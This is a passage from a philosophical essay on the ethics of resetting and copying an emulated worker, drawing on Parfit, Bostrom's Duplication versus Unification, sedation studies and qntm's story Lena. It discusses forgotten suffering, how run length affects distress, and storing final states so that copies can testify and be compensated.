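Parfit then imagines that the pain is his mother's. He is in exile, and hears that she faces months of terrible suffering before she dies. The next day he learns that the suffering has already happened and she is dead. Parfit thinks he would be nearly as distressed as before, whereas the news would be a great relief if past pain didn't matter. Learning that her final month had been free from pain would make little difference to his distress.

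Our indifference to our own past pain is therefore poor evidence that the pain didn't matter. It is even weaker evidence in Ruth's case, because only her replacement, not the instance who had the bad afternoon, gets to look back on it calmly. Anyone else who learns about that afternoon is in the exile's position.

### The case for ignoring forgotten pain

A writer on the blog Conscious Entities (2013) describes a friend who thinks a forgotten pain is no worse than no pain. The friend accepts that he would have minded the pain at the time, but asks whether he should mind it now. Since he has forgotten it, his mind is in exactly the state it would have been in without it, so he sees nothing to worry about.

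This argument works better for Ruth than for a human. A patient who takes a drug that prevents them from remembering an operation might still keep some trace of it, such as a new dislike of hospitals. Ruth's owner saved the morning snapshot before the bad afternoon began, so the snapshot can't contain any trace of that afternoon.

The friend is also right that much of the harm in a painful experience comes later. *What is the level of evidence for the amnestic effects of sedatives*, a review of sedation in children, treats amnesia as a benefit because memories of distress contribute to dental phobias. Suppose an hour of abuse from a client would leave Ruth anxious for another forty hours. If her owner resets her as soon as the abuse ends, nobody experiences those forty hours of anxiety.

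The friend's argument concerns his state of mind afterwards, so it doesn't show how bad the pain was during the first hour. Parfit replies that a man who knows he is about to die has a further reason for concern if he learns that his death will be painful, even though he will never remember the pain. If forgetting cancelled the harm, a painful death would be no worse than a painless one, and no pain would matter once the person who felt it had died.

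Some philosophers defend a narrower view about what Parfit calls a double dose of amnesia. They think I needn't be concerned beforehand about suffering if I will have no memories during it and will forget it afterward. Parfit calls this view controversial. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame quote another of his cases, in which a callous surgeon plans to operate on a conscious prisoner and wipe the prisoner's memories during the pain. Most people in the prisoner's place would probably still dread the operation. The view doesn't apply to Ruth, because she keeps her forty years of memories throughout the afternoon.

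AskPhilosophers suggests asking whether you would accept $10,000 to undergo an hour of agony and then take a drug that makes you forget it. If you would refuse, you presumably think that forgotten pain is still pain. Accepting a million dollars wouldn't show the opposite, since many people would endure an hour of agony they would remember for that much.

Carbonell (2014), in *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, asks whether a pain you will forget is less bad for you and whether you have less reason to fear it. The answers could differ for Ruth. At half past eight in the morning, she may not fear the afternoon at all if she thinks the copy will be somebody else, but the afternoon will be just as bad for whoever lives through it.

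### Sedation that blocks memory

Doctors already give patients drugs that stop them from remembering painful procedures. Andreassen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department*, followed 103 patients at a Danish hospital who received a very short-acting sedative, most of them to have a joint put back in place or a broken bone set. Staff saw signs of pain, such as moaning or grimacing, in 41 per cent of the patients. Ten minutes after waking up, all but two said they didn't remember feeling any pain. The staff rated every procedure a success.

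A grimace doesn't prove that a sedated person is consciously suffering, and some of these patients had also received opioids. But a patient who remembers no pain may still have felt some. *A study of patient‐reported pain during bone marrow aspiration and biopsy* found that patients reported pain after every procedure done with local anaesthetic alone, but after only 29.1 per cent of those done with the sedative midazolam. Midazolam may have reduced the pain or made patients forget it. The groups also already differed before the procedure, since patients with conditions such as heart failure couldn't have the sedative. Ruth's owner can partly avoid the problem of forgotten pain by asking her how she feels at four in the afternoon, rather than after the reset.

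Some people think medicine has become too relaxed about pain that patients forget. Crow complains in *Tommy Crow's Shortform* that anaesthetists often worry about whether patients will remember a procedure when they should worry about whether it hurts. Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture* argues that doctors should at least explain the issue and let patients judge whether forgotten pain matters.

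Even if a patient may reasonably agree to pain they will forget, it doesn't follow that an owner may impose such pain on Ruth. The patient goes home with a working shoulder, while the Ruth who has the bad afternoon gets nothing from it unless she cares about the template's income or considers her replacement to be herself.

### How run length changes the amount of suffering

If an erased hour of suffering still counts, resets can reduce the total or increase it. Suppose Ruth is content for the first six hours of a run and then becomes distressed as she tires, so that she spends half of a twelve-hour working day in distress. If her owner resets her after five hours, the distress never occurs. This prevents a great deal of suffering even if the owner does it only to save money.

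The opposite happens when the snapshot contains the distress. Suppose Ruth was full of dread when her owner saved her, perhaps because she had just realised what the copies were for, and the dread lasts for at least two hours. A million two-hour runs then produce two million hours of dread. The original Ruth might have got over it within hours if her owner had let her carry on, but each reset returns her to the saved moment before she can recover.

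Many snapshots might contain a little distress that soon fades. Suppose each Ruth feels half an hour of dread when she starts, and becomes distressed again after six hours. For a run of *T* hours, the share of her time spent in distress is

0.5 / *T*, if *T* is six hours or less

(*T* − 5.5) / *T*, if *T* is more than six hours

| Run length | Share of time in distress |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
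| 1.9 hours | 26% |
| 6 hours | 8% |
| 12 hours | 54% |

Ruth spends the smallest share of her time in distress when each run lasts six hours. On the straight-line fatigue curve with a six-minute reset, the most profitable run lasts 1.9 hours, which triples that share. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever a run begins badly, improves and then gets worse again. An owner who wanted to reduce her distress would have to know when she suffers as well as when she slows down.

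Removing the dread from the snapshot would do more good than any change to the run length, but an owner has a financial motive to do this only if the dread reduces output.

### Whether a million similar hours add up

The figure of two million hours counts every run separately, which is harder to defend when the experiences are exactly alike. Suppose an owner runs Ruth on two identical computers with the same inputs and no randomness, so that both go through the same states. If she is in pain, there may be two pains or only one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He treats this as a separate question from whether there are two people.

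Bostrom defends Duplication, arguing that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. Torturing somebody would also add none if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom notes that the universe may well be infinite. If it is, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do, so Unification would imply that nobody could cause any pain.

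He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will measure 3.1 degrees by mistake. We can trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if all identical experiences counted as one, there would be about as many distinct experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so our reading would be very weak evidence of the true temperature.

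Bostrom found only one published defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same sensations. Surgeons swap the brains one small piece at a time. If you start as one of these brains, you don't seem to cross the table at any one step, yet by the end you are on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. At every moment there are still two brains on the table, each producing an experience.

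Bruno (2008), in a mailing list discussion of the paper, calls the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". He has a point, because a theory can be true even if it would ruin ethics. The argument about observation is harder to dismiss, because the evidence that the universe is infinite comes from measurements, and Unification would give us less reason to trust them.

Even if Unification is true, it won't help Ruth's owner much, because it merges only experiences that are exactly alike. A million copies who wake with the same dread in the same virtual room might share their first few seconds, but their experiences diverge once each opens a different client's file. To keep them identical, the owner would have to give them all the same file, and they would all produce the same tax return.

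A weaker view is that very similar experiences count for less in total than the same number of different ones. This has some appeal for pleasures, if variety is part of what makes the world good. It is much less convincing for pain, since one person's toothache doesn't hurt any less when someone else has the same kind.

Engineers sometimes run a calculation twice to catch errors, which raises the question of whether backup hardware also duplicates experience. Bostrom thinks the answer depends on whether the two halves of the system could respond independently to different inputs. If Ruth's machine has two of every component, and each pair combines its results before passing them on, there is still only one stream of experience. If two complete machines run her side by side and compare answers at the end of the day, there are two. An owner might therefore double her suffering without meaning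 to start a second worker.

Bostrom and Shulman likewise hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If a million hours of dread are therefore a million times as bad as one hour, a million contented mornings must be a million times as good as one morning.

### A fictional worker who starts cheerful

qntm's short story *Lena* (2021), published on the author's website, is written as an encyclopedia article about a snapshot. Researchers scan a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo in 2031, before anybody knows how people will treat emulations. His emulation therefore starts up excited and friendly, and wants to know which experiment he is in. Later volunteers know what to expect, so most other emulations start up in a much worse mood.

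Users have found by trial and error that Acevedo works best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. If they give an earlier date, he becomes suspicious because his virtual surroundings are too good. If they give a much later one, he asks awkward questions about world events. Users explain the original Acevedo's absence as a one-off, and say that he is overworked because the research has been such a success. Acevedo does very well at first on dull jobs like driving or operating warehouse machines, if he works about a third of the time. His work gets worse within 200 to 300 subjective hours, and he revolts within another hundred.

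A user who reset him after 200 hours would get his best work and would probably spare him the worst of his misery. But every run would still begin with a lie. He would never find out, because each reset would erase his memory of the previous run, even after his users had repeated the same conversation with him a thousand times.

In qntm's story "Lena", users put the less willing emulations through procedures with names like "red-washing" to make them cooperate. The story doesn't explain these procedures, but they sound unpleasant. In the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)*, TophWells finds it odd that users repeat the procedure at every start when they could do it once and save the result. Shulman's method of briefing one copy and saving her would do that. A million runs would need one procedure instead of a million, although every worker would start with the memory of it.

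TophWells reads *Lena* as a parable about slavery and labour rights, and mentions that the story's author later wrote a post called *"Lena" isn't about uploading*. The hours and dates in the story serve the plot and aren't evidence of how a real emulation would behave. The story is useful because it shows how a cheerful snapshot can make mistreatment easier.

### Workers who can't complain later

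Suppose one of Ruth's supervisors abuses her in 5 per cent of runs. A human accountant who worked five hundred two-hour shifts would be abused about 25 times. She would recognise a pattern, and could describe it to a court and compare her experience with her colleagues'. Five hundred copies of Ruth would go through the same amount of abuse, but about 475 would have nothing to report. The others would each remember a single incident, which might look like bad luck, and would be erased within two hours.

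An inspector who interviewed a hundred copies at the end of their runs would hear roughly five complaints, and one who interviewed them at the start would hear none. Ruth could leave notes for her successors, but her owner controls the files and could delete the notes. She might also struggle to convince the next Ruth, who remembers the supervisor as pleasant.

A survey of people who have forgotten what happened can be misleading. Patients at the Danish hospital were highly satisfied, and only the notes staff made during the procedures showed how many had shown signs of pain. An owner could similarly publish excellent satisfaction scores from rested copies of Ruth. Finding out how the workers were really treated would require a record made at the time of the abuse, and the supervisor shouldn't keep it.

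### Keeping final states for a later remedy

If an owner stored each instance's final state, a court could later restart the instance of Ruth that worked on a particular afternoon and ask her what happened. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about advanced AI systems, think it would be ideal to save the full state at every step of every run, but they expect this to cost too much.

Their lower-storage option would keep only Ruth's starting snapshot and a record of her inputs. To recover her final state, a court would have to run her through the whole afternoon again. If two runs really contain twice as much experience, this would repeat the abuse. With a stored final state, the court could start from six o'clock, when the abuse is over and she remembers it.

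The court might not need every final state. Suppose an owner stores a random one in a thousand out of a million runs. If the supervisor abused 5 per cent of them, about fifty of the thousand stored Ruths could testify, which should be enough to establish the pattern. But about 49,950 other victims would be gone, and nobody could help them. Storing every final state would probably add only about 1 per cent to running costs, so keeping only a sample would save little.

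Stored files may also contain clients' secrets, which could be why the owner wanted the workers to forget. To protect those secrets, a copy of an investigator could question Ruth inside Hanson's sealed computer and send out only a yes or no on whether somebody had abused her.

Compensation would mean running the victims again under better conditions. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing early AI systems partly so that society can restrict them for safety now and compensate them later, when the risks are lower. In Ruth's case, suppose a court awards each of the 50,000 victims one pleasant subjective week. That comes to 8.4 million hours, or about $25 million at $3 an hour, whereas the original million runs cost only $6 million. If computing later became a hundred times cheaper, the bill would fall to about $250,000. Each Ruth would have to judge whether a good week made up for a bad afternoon,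 but she would at least remember both. Paying the template instead would be much simpler, but it would compensate the victim only if the template and the victim are the same person.

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg discusses emulations that turn out to be severely distressed, for example because of a faulty scan. Doctors may have to choose between letting a human patient suffer and letting the patient die, but an emulation's operator can stop the suffering and store her in case somebody later learns how to help. Sandberg notes that storing her forever would be the same as deleting her, so storage raises the question of whether she has a right to be revived.

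A copy of Ruth who has had a dreadful afternoon may not want to be stored. She might prefer deletion to waking up in fifty years, still upset and among strangers. In *Lena*, the original Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy of himself deleted. Ruth's owner could ask her before storing her, though an owner with something to hide would want her to choose deletion because it leaves no record.

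A stored final state is also dangerous, since anyone who stole it could start Ruth at her worst moment as often as they liked. The supervisor's employer would be a poor choice to look after it. An independent archive could hold the files, with a fixed date by which someone must either revive each Ruth or explain to a court why not.
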